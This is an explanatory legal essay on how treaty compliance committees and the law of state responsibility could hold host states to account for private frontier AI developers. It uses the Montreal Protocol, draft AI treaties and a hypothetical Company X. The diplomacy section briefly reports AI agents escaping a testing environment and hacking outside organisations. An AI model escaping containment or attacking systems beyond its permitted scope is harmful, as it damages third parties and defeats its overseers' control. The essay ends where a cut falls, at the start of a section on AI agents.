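# State responsibility for private AI developers under treaty compliance procedures

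## The problem: committees examine states, but companies build the AI

A compliance committee is a body that a treaty's members create to examine whether each of them is meeting its obligations, and to recommend or decide a response when one is not. The members, called parties, are states or sometimes the European Union. Companies are not parties. Environmental treaties have relied on such committees since the early 1990s. Governments are now discussing international rules for artificial intelligence, and a similar committee is one option for supervising compliance with them.

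A few private companies, known as frontier developers, train most of the world's leading general-purpose AI models. If one of them exceeded a limit that states had agreed on, the committee would examine only a state. This would most likely be the host state, meaning a state with jurisdiction over the developer or over the data centres it uses. That state would not have caused the shortfall, which is the gap between what the treaty requires and what happened. The law of state responsibility and the wording of the treaty determine how much of the shortfall the host state must answer for.

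### The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Private firms make and trade those chemicals, so a party's compliance depends heavily on what its industry does. This makes the protocol's compliance committee a useful model for AI. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) sets out the committee's rules.

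Ten states sit on the Implementation Committee, and each names a person to represent it. The Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all the treaty's members, elects the states for two years with regard to geographical balance. A state may serve two terms in a row before it has to take a year off. The committee normally meets twice a year.

A case can begin in three ways. One party may write to the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, with reservations about another party's conduct and information to back them up. The Secretariat may notice a possible problem while preparing its own report. It then asks the party for information, and passes the matter on if it gets no answer within about three months or cannot settle the question informally. Or a party may report itself because it cannot comply fully "despite having made its best, bona fide efforts". So a party can be out of compliance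 with the Protocol even if it has tried as hard as it can.

When one party complains about another, the Secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint. The other party then has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances call for it, and the file goes to the committee no later than six months after the complaint arrived.

The committee's powers are modest. It can ask for further information through the Secretariat, and it can gather information inside a party's territory only if that party invites it. It must identify the facts and possible causes of the case "as best it can", look for an amicable solution, and send its recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides. The Meeting may call for steps to bring the party back into full compliance, including steps to help it. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* reprints an indicative list of measures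 that the parties might take, next to an earlier version of the procedure. The measures range from technical and financial assistance, through formal cautions, to the suspension of some of a party's rights and privileges under the treaty.

Lawyers often describe compliance procedures as a softer alternative to a court. In *General and Conceptual Issues*, Voigt and Foster (2024) contrast the two by timing and scope. Dispute settlement usually concerns an existing dispute between two states, whereas a committee can examine a problem early, return to it, and consider scientific and economic information that litigants might have no reason to raise. Voigt and Foster also distinguish older procedures such as the Montreal Protocol's, which contain some elements of enforcement, from newer ones such as the Paris Agreement's, which do not. The choice matters for AI because a committee modelled on the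 newer procedures would have few means of responding to a host state that declined to act.

The sixteen paragraphs do not mention companies. A party that is the subject of a complaint may take part in the committee's discussion of it, though not in drafting the recommendations. The manufacturer whose chemicals led to the complaint has no such right, and the committee has no power to summon the manufacturer, demand its records or address a recommendation to it. The committee may consider other information that the Secretariat receives and forwards, which could presumably include a company's documents, and nothing prevents it from identifying a company's conduct as one of the "possible causes" of a shortfall. But the Meeting then addresses any request for action to the party.

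This also makes the party under examination a main source of evidence about itself, which is a known weakness. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind the members of the World Health Organization, states score their own readiness for disease outbreaks. Voigt and Foster report an estimate that these scores run 20 per cent higher than those given by joint teams of external and local experts. Those governments were grading their own public health systems, whereas a government reporting on an AI company would be describing a private data centre, about which the company may well know more than the government.

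### What makes a shortfall the state's own wrong

State responsibility means the legal consequences a state faces for an internationally wrongful act. The standard definition of such an act comes from the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. An act or omission is internationally wrongful when it is attributable to the state and breaches one of that state's international obligations.

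Attribution is the set of rules that determine whose conduct legally counts as a state's. Due diligence is the standard of care a state must meet in preventing harm or breaches by private persons under its jurisdiction.

A company's act can make its host state responsible in two ways. The company's conduct may count as the state's own, for instance because the state directed it. Otherwise, the complaint against the state concerns what its own officials did or failed to do, for example if parliament passed no law or the regulator ignored a warning. Attribution is easy in such a complaint because parliaments and regulators are organs of the state, so the dispute is about breach, and in particular about how much care the state owed.

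A compliance committee doesn't have to settle any of this before it acts. Montreal's committee looks into "non-compliance" and can recommend assistance without deciding whether the party has committed an internationally wrongful act. But if a committee wants to go beyond assistance, or a state wants compensation, it will be much harder to avoid deciding who was at fault.

### AI diplomacy in late 2026

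The recent diplomacy followed several incidents at private companies. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked outside organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders who signed it want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of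 serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

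Twenty-two people signed the appeal at its launch, representing the European Commission and twenty countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. That is a serious gap, because the United States and China are the two leading AI powers. The newspaper also pointed out that the appeal is not binding, sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime.

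France took the lead seven weeks later. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron convened governments and AI companies, partly by video, and the meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, and this time so did the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the endorsers, but NTV does not.

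ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Developers promised to tell the public what their systems can do and what risks they know of, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, to build in ways to interrupt them, and to strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, to protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty. Governments have therefore accepted that this responsibility needs to be allocated, but they have not yet allocated it.

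The companies that signed do not always come from states that signed. Cohere and Mistral AI signed, as did their host states, Canada and France. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but the United States did not, although its Treasury secretary attended the meeting. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Three American companies have therefore made public promises to which their own government is not committed, and a committee that examined only states could not hold them to those promises.

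The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacked any means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Macron's office announced neither a timetable nor sanctions, Libnanews (2026) reported. A non-binding declaration also creates no international obligation to breach, so a government that ignored its Paris promises would not, by that alone, commit an internationally wrongful act.

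The United States and China have been talking separately. Senior officials met on 20 September, ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and pledged further talks on AI safety (The Straits Times). After the presidents met, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). These are the host states that matter most, so the channel may prove more useful than either declaration. But the channel and the talks do not in themselves limit what a company in either country may train.

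None of these initiatives includes a committee that can find a party in non-compliance. The September signatories asked UN members to explore an institution, and the Paris signatories agreed to study a mechanism for cooperation. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it relies on a conference of the parties and on their own reports. For now, anyone designing such a committee for AI has to work largely by analogy with other fields.

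### Company X and State A

An invented case makes the analogy easier to test. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^27 operations without a licence. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Company X, in State A, performs an unlicensed run of 3 × 10^27 operations, three times the threshold. The case has three variants:

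- **Variant 1:** State A had a good licensing law, and Company X deceived the regulator.
- **Variant 2:** State A had no such law.
- **Variant 3:** State A knew about the run and encouraged it.

Under a procedure like Montreal's, State B learns of the run and complains to the Secretariat, which forwards the complaint to State A within two weeks. State A has three months to answer. If Company X's data centre could sustain 10^21 operations a second, the run would pass the treaty's threshold after about twelve days and finish in about five weeks, so the model might well exist before State A's reply was due. The committee then asks State A for the facts. In variant 1, where Company X has already deceived the regulator, State A may have little reliable information to pass on. In variant 2, where there is no licensing law, it may lack the legal power to demand the company's records. A state that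 encouraged the run has strong reason to say as little as possible and not to invite the committee to visit.

The three variants also raise different legal questions. Variant 3 raises the question of attribution, which is whether State A's encouragement went far enough to make the run State A's own. This may be hard to judge because governments support their AI companies in many ordinary ways. Canada, for example, announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, according to Global News, but funding a company is very different from encouraging it to break a treaty. In variant 2, the obvious complaint is State A's own omission. Variant 1 is the hardest on State A, because it passed the required law and was lied to.

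State B, though, sees the same shortfall every time. A company has trained a model using 3 × 10^27 operations, which the treaty did not allow. Whether State A can defend itself by pointing to its good law depends first on what it promised. It may have guaranteed that no unlicensed run would take place on its territory, or it may have promised only to pass a licensing law and make a reasonable effort to enforce it.

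## What the state promises: a result, an effort or a law

Treaties use different kinds of promise to make a state answer for private behaviour. An obligation of result is a promise to bring about a stated outcome, and if that outcome does not occur, effort is no defence. An obligation of conduct, or obligation of means, is a promise to make a required effort, so a bad outcome alone does not breach it. A duty to legislate is a promise to pass a certain kind of law and apply it.

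The categories overlap because passing a law is also a result. A single treaty often contains all three. The International Law Commission considered the distinction between result and conduct helpful in deciding when a breach has occurred, but its 2001 articles set no separate rules for either. A committee would have to rely on the wording of the particular clause.

### How existing treaties word the promise

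The Montreal Protocol's production limits are obligations of result. Each party must keep its annual production of a group of ozone-depleting chemicals within a ceiling. The government multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by a factor for the damage it does to the ozone layer, then adds up the results for the whole country. If the ceiling is 1,000 weighted tonnes and three private companies make 400 each, the country is 200 over its limit. The Implementation Committee does not need to know which company produced the excess, or whether the government approved of it, to find that the country exceeded its limit.

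Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each party to legislate. The party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and must back the prohibition with criminal penalties. If a private chemist secretly makes nerve agent in a country that has such a law and enforces it, the country has kept this promise. A country without such a law has broken the promise, even if nobody there has ever tried to make nerve agent. The same article obliges parties not to permit forbidden activities in any place under their control, so a government that knowingly tolerates such activities is in breach even if it has a good law.

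Drafters usually create an obligation of conduct with phrases such as "reasonable efforts" or "appropriate measures". Any dispute is then about whether the government did enough, which depends on the standard of due diligence.

The verb "ensure" is harder to classify. It appears in the Montreal Protocol's limits and in the rules on deep-sea mining, which require a state to ensure that the contractors it sponsors behave lawfully. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted the mining duty as one of best possible efforts. The meaning probably depends on what the state must ensure. A government can reasonably answer for a national production total, whereas a contractor's behaviour is up to the contractor. A clause obliging State A to "ensure" that no company trains a model above a threshold could be read as a duty of result or of effort,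 and State A's lawyers would certainly cite the mining case to argue for effort.

### Does a result obligation make attribution unnecessary?

If a treaty does contain an obligation of result, State B has a short argument against State A:

1. State A promised that no unlicensed training run above 10^27 operations would take place on its territory.
2. The promise covers every such run, whoever carries it out.
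3. Company X carried out such a run on State A's territory.
4. When a promised outcome fails, the state that promised it has failed to do what it undertook, and that failure is the state's own.

State A is therefore in breach, whether or not Company X was acting on its behalf. State responsibility still requires conduct attributable to the state, but here that conduct is State A's failure to deliver the outcome, and Company X's run is only evidence of that failure.

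Most real disputes would be about the first two premises, since State A would say that it had only promised to try. The third is a question of fact, though a committee that can visit only by invitation may struggle to establish how large the run was. The fourth is the most open to a principled objection, because it seems odd to say that State A failed to do something if it did everything it could. State B can answer that ordinary guarantees work this way. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank money when the friend defaults, even if he could not have prevented it, because he accepted that risk when he signed.

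State A is in breach because it gave a guarantee, but that doesn't show that states ought to give such guarantees. One objection is that State A would be blamed for something it could not prevent. Under international law, force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible. The exception is narrow, however, and is not available to a state that assumed the risk. State B would argue that State A assumed the risk by promising a result.

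The objection is also stronger for AI than for ozone. Limits on producing ozone-depleting substances cover a whole year, so if one factory makes too much, the government can cut other factories' quotas later that year. A training run is a single event, so once Company X passes the threshold, State A cannot offset the excess by restraining other developers.

There are still good reasons to put the risk on State A. Unlike State B, it can license Company X, inspect its data centre and punish it. Under an obligation of conduct, State B or the committee would also have to show that State A's supervision was inadequate, using evidence held mostly by State A and Company X. An obligation of result removes the need for that evidence. The consequences need not be harsh, since a committee like the Montreal Protocol's can find a shortfall and recommend assistance. State A would have much more reason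 to complain if the finding led straight to sanctions.

The other objection is that states may refuse to join on such terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the related problem of how an agreement that caps the computing power used in training should eventually end. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, particularly if the other parties have no physical means of halting its AI development. A great power would then comply mainly to protect its reputation. A government in that position might well hesitate to guarantee the behaviour of every company on its territory.

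But governments have accepted demanding terms before. Finke notes that states agreed to international nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have considered costly or intrusive, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. Every member of the United Nations has accepted the Montreal Protocol's result obligations, although poorer countries received money and extra time. An exit clause might also help, and Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Company X's run takes about five weeks, so State A could not use such a clause to avoid its obligations for a run it had just discovered.

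Drafters could also choose results that a government is able to deliver. It is reasonable to hold a state to a promise about where its large data centres are, because they are expensive, fixed in place and hard to hide, but less reasonable to hold it to a promise that no company will ever lie about what it is computing. A treaty could instead require the state to stop a hidden training run and secure the model within a set time of discovering it.

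### The wording of proposed AI treaties

The most detailed draft comes from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would also limit the training runs and research that might lead there. The drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law", so their choice of verbs may not be deliberate. The draft nonetheless contains all three kinds of promise:

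| What the clause covers | Key words | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence (Article I) | "shall prohibit and prevent" | Law, plus either result or conduct |
| Training above 10^24 operations (Article IV) | "ban and prohibit"; "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" | Law and probably conduct |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations (Article IV) | "shall report any training run" | Result |
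| Location of large clusters of AI chips (Article V) | "shall ensure" | Probably result |
| Sale and aggregation of AI chips (Article V) | "reasonable efforts to monitor" | Conduct |
| Penalties for restricted research (Article IX) | "enact or amend legal statutes" | Law |

"Prevent" is ambiguous in the same way as "ensure". It may mean that the state must succeed in stopping the activity, or that it must take proper steps to stop it.

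"Not permit" seems weaker, because a government does not ordinarily permit something it has banned and does not know about. Another part of Article IV supports this interpretation. If a party "discovers" a training run above the limit, it must report the run to the treaty's agency and halt it. The drafters apparently expected some forbidden runs to begin without the government's knowledge. State A could therefore argue that it never permitted Company X's run, even though the run was 3,000 times larger than this draft allows.

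The reporting duty makes no such allowance. A party must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before they start, including those of private companies, and the text has no exception for runs that a company conceals. Read literally, the draft would put a deceived government in breach if a company hid a run in this range, but possibly not if it hid one above the limit, which the drafters probably did not intend.

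Only some consequences depend on a finding against the state. The agency's Executive Council can call for sanctions if it determines that there was a violation. But Article XII also allows parties to take "Protective Actions" against "a State or other actor" as a last resort, if there is credible evidence of an attempt to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Another country could therefore attack a data centre in State A even if State A had kept all its own promises.

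*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a closely related draft published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It states the parties' duties in the present tense. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence and "does not engage in or permit" activities that materially advance towards it. The change of tense doesn't affect the kind of promise, so "prevent" is still ambiguous.

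*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a computing threshold. The treaty would mandate audits of a developer's models, security and governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In summary form, the proposal describes what happens to developers but does not specify what each state owes. It is closest to a duty to legislate, since a government would ordinarily need domestic law to make a private company submit to audits or obey an order to pause.

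*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) takes principles from both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The chemical treaty is the more useful model for private breaches because its Article VII deals directly with private people and companies. Under the nuclear treaty, the central promise of non-nuclear states is not to make or acquire nuclear weapons themselves.

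The compute threshold also affects how hard a promise is to keep. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil proposed regulating training above 10^21 operations, while the campaign group PauseAI proposed 10^25, ten thousand times higher. A state can guarantee the conduct of a handful of companies above a high threshold much more easily than that of everyone who might cross a low one.

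### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have also negotiated a real treaty on AI, but it commits them to much less where private companies are concerned. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, each party "shall apply" the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from other private actors' AI activities in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose.

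Each party chooses how to do this and states its choice in a declaration. It may apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI of the convention to private actors, or take "other appropriate measures". In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that a party does not necessarily need new legislation and may use administrative or voluntary measures. So a government could rely partly on promises from companies. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

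The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three signatories' choices on private actors. Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to them. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, for companies that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them there. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, which it did not specify.

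Even the stricter choice falls well short of a guarantee. Most of the duties in those chapters require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, accountability or risk management. The explanatory report refers to "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means", but the required result is that a party's domestic law conforms with its human rights obligations. A company's misconduct would not by itself show that the law was deficient. In practice, this is closer to a duty to legislate than to the Montreal Protocol's production ceilings.

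Company X's run would probably not fall under the convention. Article 3 exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a test in which an AI agent escapes and steals personal data, but probably not a training run that merely exceeds a computing threshold. It also does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

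The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October the Dutch Treaty Database listed twenty-one signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but the EU's ratification was still the only one. China had not signed.

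The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments show their support for regulating AI. Signatories have a duty not to defeat its object and purpose while they decide whether to ratify. Portfolio suggests that some governments hesitate because ratification takes parliamentary and legal work at home, and because a conference of the parties would then begin to interpret the text and monitor how they apply it. The convention's terms are lenient, yet after two years no individual state had accepted them, which complicates the argument that strict terms keep states away.

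### Company X under each promise

Suppose the treaty on training runs came in three versions. In the result version, State A guarantees that no unlicensed run above 10^27 operations will take place on its territory. In the conduct version, it promises to make reasonable efforts to prevent such runs. In the legislation version, it promises to pass and apply a licensing law.

| What happened | Result | Conduct | Legislation |
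|---|---|---|---|
| **Variant 1:** State A had a good law and Company X deceived the regulator | Falls short | Complies if its supervision was adequate | Complies if it applied the law |
| **Variant 2:** State A had no law | Falls short | Almost certainly falls short | Falls short, even before the run |
| **Variant 3:** State A knew about the run and encouraged it | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short, because it had no law or did not apply it |

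The choice of promise therefore matters most to a government that was deceived. In variant 1, State A breaches the result version as soon as the run passes the threshold. Under the conduct version, the committee would have to examine what the regulator checked and whether it missed obvious warnings. Under the legislation version, the committee would ask whether State A had applied its law, including by taking action against Company X once the deception was discovered.

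In variant 2, a duty to legislate would let the committee find a shortfall as soon as the deadline for passing the law went by, perhaps years before any company trained a forbidden model. With a result obligation, the committee would have to wait for the training run.

Many countries are in a position like variant 2 today. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that it classes as hosting no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. If a treaty obliged them to impose this requirement, nearly all twenty would have to pass new laws.

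Variant 3 shows a weakness in all three versions. The treaty forbids only unlicensed runs, so if State A wanted the run to go ahead, it could have given Company X a licence. Even the result version would not prevent this unless the treaty also limited the licences that a state may grant. In the invented case State A issued no licence, and it breaks its promise under all three versions. State B may also want to argue that State A's encouragement made Company X's run an act of State A itself.

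## When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the conduct of a state. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on the 2001 articles, this limits a state's responsibility to what it does as an organisation and recognises that private people act on their own account. A state is therefore not responsible for a person or company merely because of nationality, residence or incorporation. Company X's conduct is not attributed to State A merely because the company has its headquarters there, pays tax there and employs its citizens.

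The rule is older than the articles. In 1923 gunmen on Greek territory killed several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state was responsible for such a crime only if it had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it and bring the criminals to justice. The killings did not count as Greece's own act merely because they happened there.

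Four of the exceptions in the 2001 articles matter for AI companies. They cover government bodies, companies with delegated public powers, companies that the state instructs or controls, and conduct that the state later adopts as its own. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily.

### Government laboratories and delegated powers

Under Article 4, anything a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. Organs include ministries, parliaments, courts, police forces and local councils. The official's rank and the commercial nature of the activity make no difference. If a provincial government in State A trained the forbidden model with its own staff, the training run would be State A's act, even if the national government had no constitutional power to stop it. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

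A state-owned laboratory is not necessarily an organ of the state. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, a programme to train scientific AI models using the supercomputers of the national laboratories. The department is plainly an organ, but private contractors run most of those laboratories. A training run that the department ordered would be an act of the United States, whoever operated the machines. If a contractor secretly used the supercomputers for its own project, the United States could argue much more strongly that the run was private.

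China Telecom is a state-owned telephone company that also trains large language models. Its AI institute published a technical report on its newer TeleChat models in July 2025. State ownership does not make the company an organ of the state. The International Law Commission notes that international law respects the separate legal identity of companies, even those a state created by special law, unless the corporate form is a device for fraud or evasion. China would be responsible for a TeleChat training run as its own conduct if a ministry had ordered it, or if the institute worked in practice as a department of a ministry.

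Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that exercise public powers under domestic law. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with its own police force. An arrest by the railway police is an act of the state, but selling a ticket is not. Suppose State A passed a law allowing Company X to inspect its competitors' data centres and issue their training licences. If Company X wrongly licensed a competitor, that would count as an act of State A. Company X's training of its own model would still be private, because the law gave it no public power to train models.

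A permit to train a model does not meet the condition in Article 5, which requires the law to authorise the activity specifically as an exercise of public authority, not just allow it as part of regulating an industry. Likewise, the companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026 did not become public bodies by promising internal controls and outside audits.

### How much control is enough

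Most disputes about frontier developers would probably concern Article 8, which covers people and companies acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct in dispute. Courts have disagreed about how much control is required, and they developed their tests in cases about armed groups.

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua argued that the contras were so dependent on this support that the United States should answer for everything they did. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) disagreed in 1986. It held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' abuses only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they were committed. The court found the United States responsible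 for its support of the contras, but not for everything they did.

The Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. In an extract in IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, the Chamber reasoned that members of an organised group generally follow its rules and the authority of its leader. It was therefore enough for the state to have "overall control" of the group as a whole, without ordering each operation. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*, the state had to equip and finance the group and also help to coordinate or plan its military activity.

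The ICJ returned to the subject in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide. Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army that carried out the massacre at Srebrenica. The Court rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility. It said that the tribunal in the Tadić case had not needed to rule on state responsibility, since it was trying an individual, and that the looser test overstretched the connection between a state and the people it supported. It also accepted Article 8 as customary international law, which binds states without a treaty.

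The Court could have treated the Bosnian Serb forces like a state organ if they had been completely dependent on Serbia, but it found that they had some real independence, partly because their leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy. It also found that Serbia had not given instructions for the massacre and did not have effective control of the operation, so Serbia was not responsible for committing genocide. Morgan-Foster and Savoie's *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (2007) explains that Serbia had, however, breached its separate duty to prevent the killing of more than 7,000 people. The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007) adds that Serbia had failed to cooperate fully with the tribunal.

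Effective control is the safer test to apply to AI companies, because the ICJ has endorsed it twice and the overall control test in Tadić was about military groups. An argument for overall control is that a company has managers, rules and a chain of command, which were the Appeals Chamber's reasons for looking at a group as a whole. But a government that helps to plan a company's research programme doesn't necessarily expect the company to break a treaty, whereas one that helps to plan an armed group's campaign knows that the group will use violence.

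### Defence contracts and state shareholdings

In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts give the department influence over what it buys, but not effective control of everything those companies train. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused the department's demand that it lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The United States could cite that refusal as evidence of the company's independence, much as the ICJ relied on the disagreements between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leaders.

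A different contract could change the answer. If State A hired Company X to carry out the run of 3 × 10^27 operations, the run would be State A's act because Company X was following its instructions. If State A ordered a lawful run of 5 × 10^26 operations and Company X made it six times larger, State A would have a good defence, because a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully. But if State A's officials had effective control of the run, for example because they managed the data centre and decided when to stop, the run would be State A's act even if Company X's engineers had ignored a particular instruction.

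Under the overall control test, State B could succeed with less evidence, such as proof that State A financed Company X, supplied its chips and helped plan its training programme. It would not have to show that anyone in government had discussed this training run.

A state's shareholding in a company also counts for little towards attribution on its own. Intel, which makes chips rather than frontier models, announced in August 2025 that the US government would take a 9.9 per cent stake without a board seat. Reuters reported in March 2025 that funds backed by the city of Hangzhou had joined a financing round of more than a billion yuan for Zhipu, a Beijing developer. Even full ownership would not be enough. The International Law Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company in Iran seized property. A tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that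 the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure.

The same tribunal did attribute conduct to Iran where the state had used its control of a company to achieve a particular result. For a frontier developer, the important evidence would be something like a board minute showing that a state-appointed director had insisted on starting the run without a licence. An oral instruction would have the same legal effect, but State B would find it much harder to prove.

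### A request to keep the run going

A government might also become involved after a run has begun. For example, a ministry might learn of Company X's run, realise that the model would be useful for intelligence work and ask the company not to stop. There is no public record of the United States or China asking a developer to continue a run in breach of an international limit, because no such limit exists.

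The timing of that request would matter. Company X's run passes the treaty's threshold after about twelve days. If the ministry asks the company to continue on day five, and it does so on the ministry's behalf, the run crosses the threshold on State A's instructions. If the request comes on day twenty, the company has already performed about 1.7 × 10^27 operations without instructions. Article 8 would then cover only the remaining 1.3 × 10^27, unless State A also adopted the earlier part of the run as its own.

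Under Article 11, conduct that was private at the time becomes an act of the state "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The leading example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The ICJ did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, although Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's own act after Ayatollah Khomeini announced a policy of continuing it to put pressure on the United States, and other authorities complied.

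Governments often approve of private conduct without accepting responsibility for it, so a minister could congratulate Company X on its model without making the training run State A's own. If State A took over the data centre, declared the run a national project and ordered the engineers to finish it, it would be hard to deny that State A had adopted the run. Buying access to the finished model falls between these cases, and I think most courts would treat it as ordinary procurement unless State A had also endorsed how Company X made the model.

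Adoption can help State B when it suspects that State A instructed Company X but cannot prove it. The Commission discusses the capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960 by a group of Israelis, whom Israel's foreign minister described as volunteers. Israel's later adoption of the capture could resolve any doubt about whether it had directed them. A state can even accept responsibility for conduct that it tried to prevent and regrets, as long as it makes that intention clear. State A's lawyers would therefore want to check any press statement in which a minister planned to "take full responsibility" for Company X.

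In variant 3, State A knew about the run and encouraged it, but the invented facts include no instruction. In the Nicaragua case, a close parallel, the ICJ found that the United States had encouraged the contras to break humanitarian law when it gave them a manual on psychological warfare. The court still did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. State A's encouragement would likewise be its own act, and could breach a promise "not to permit" the run. The run itself would remain Company X's conduct unless State B could show that State A had instructed, controlled or adopted it.

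### When an AI agent does something nobody asked for

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a person approving each one. If an agent causes harm abroad, State B has to link the agent to the company and the company to State A before it can treat the harm as State A's act, and evidence for one link does not prove the other.

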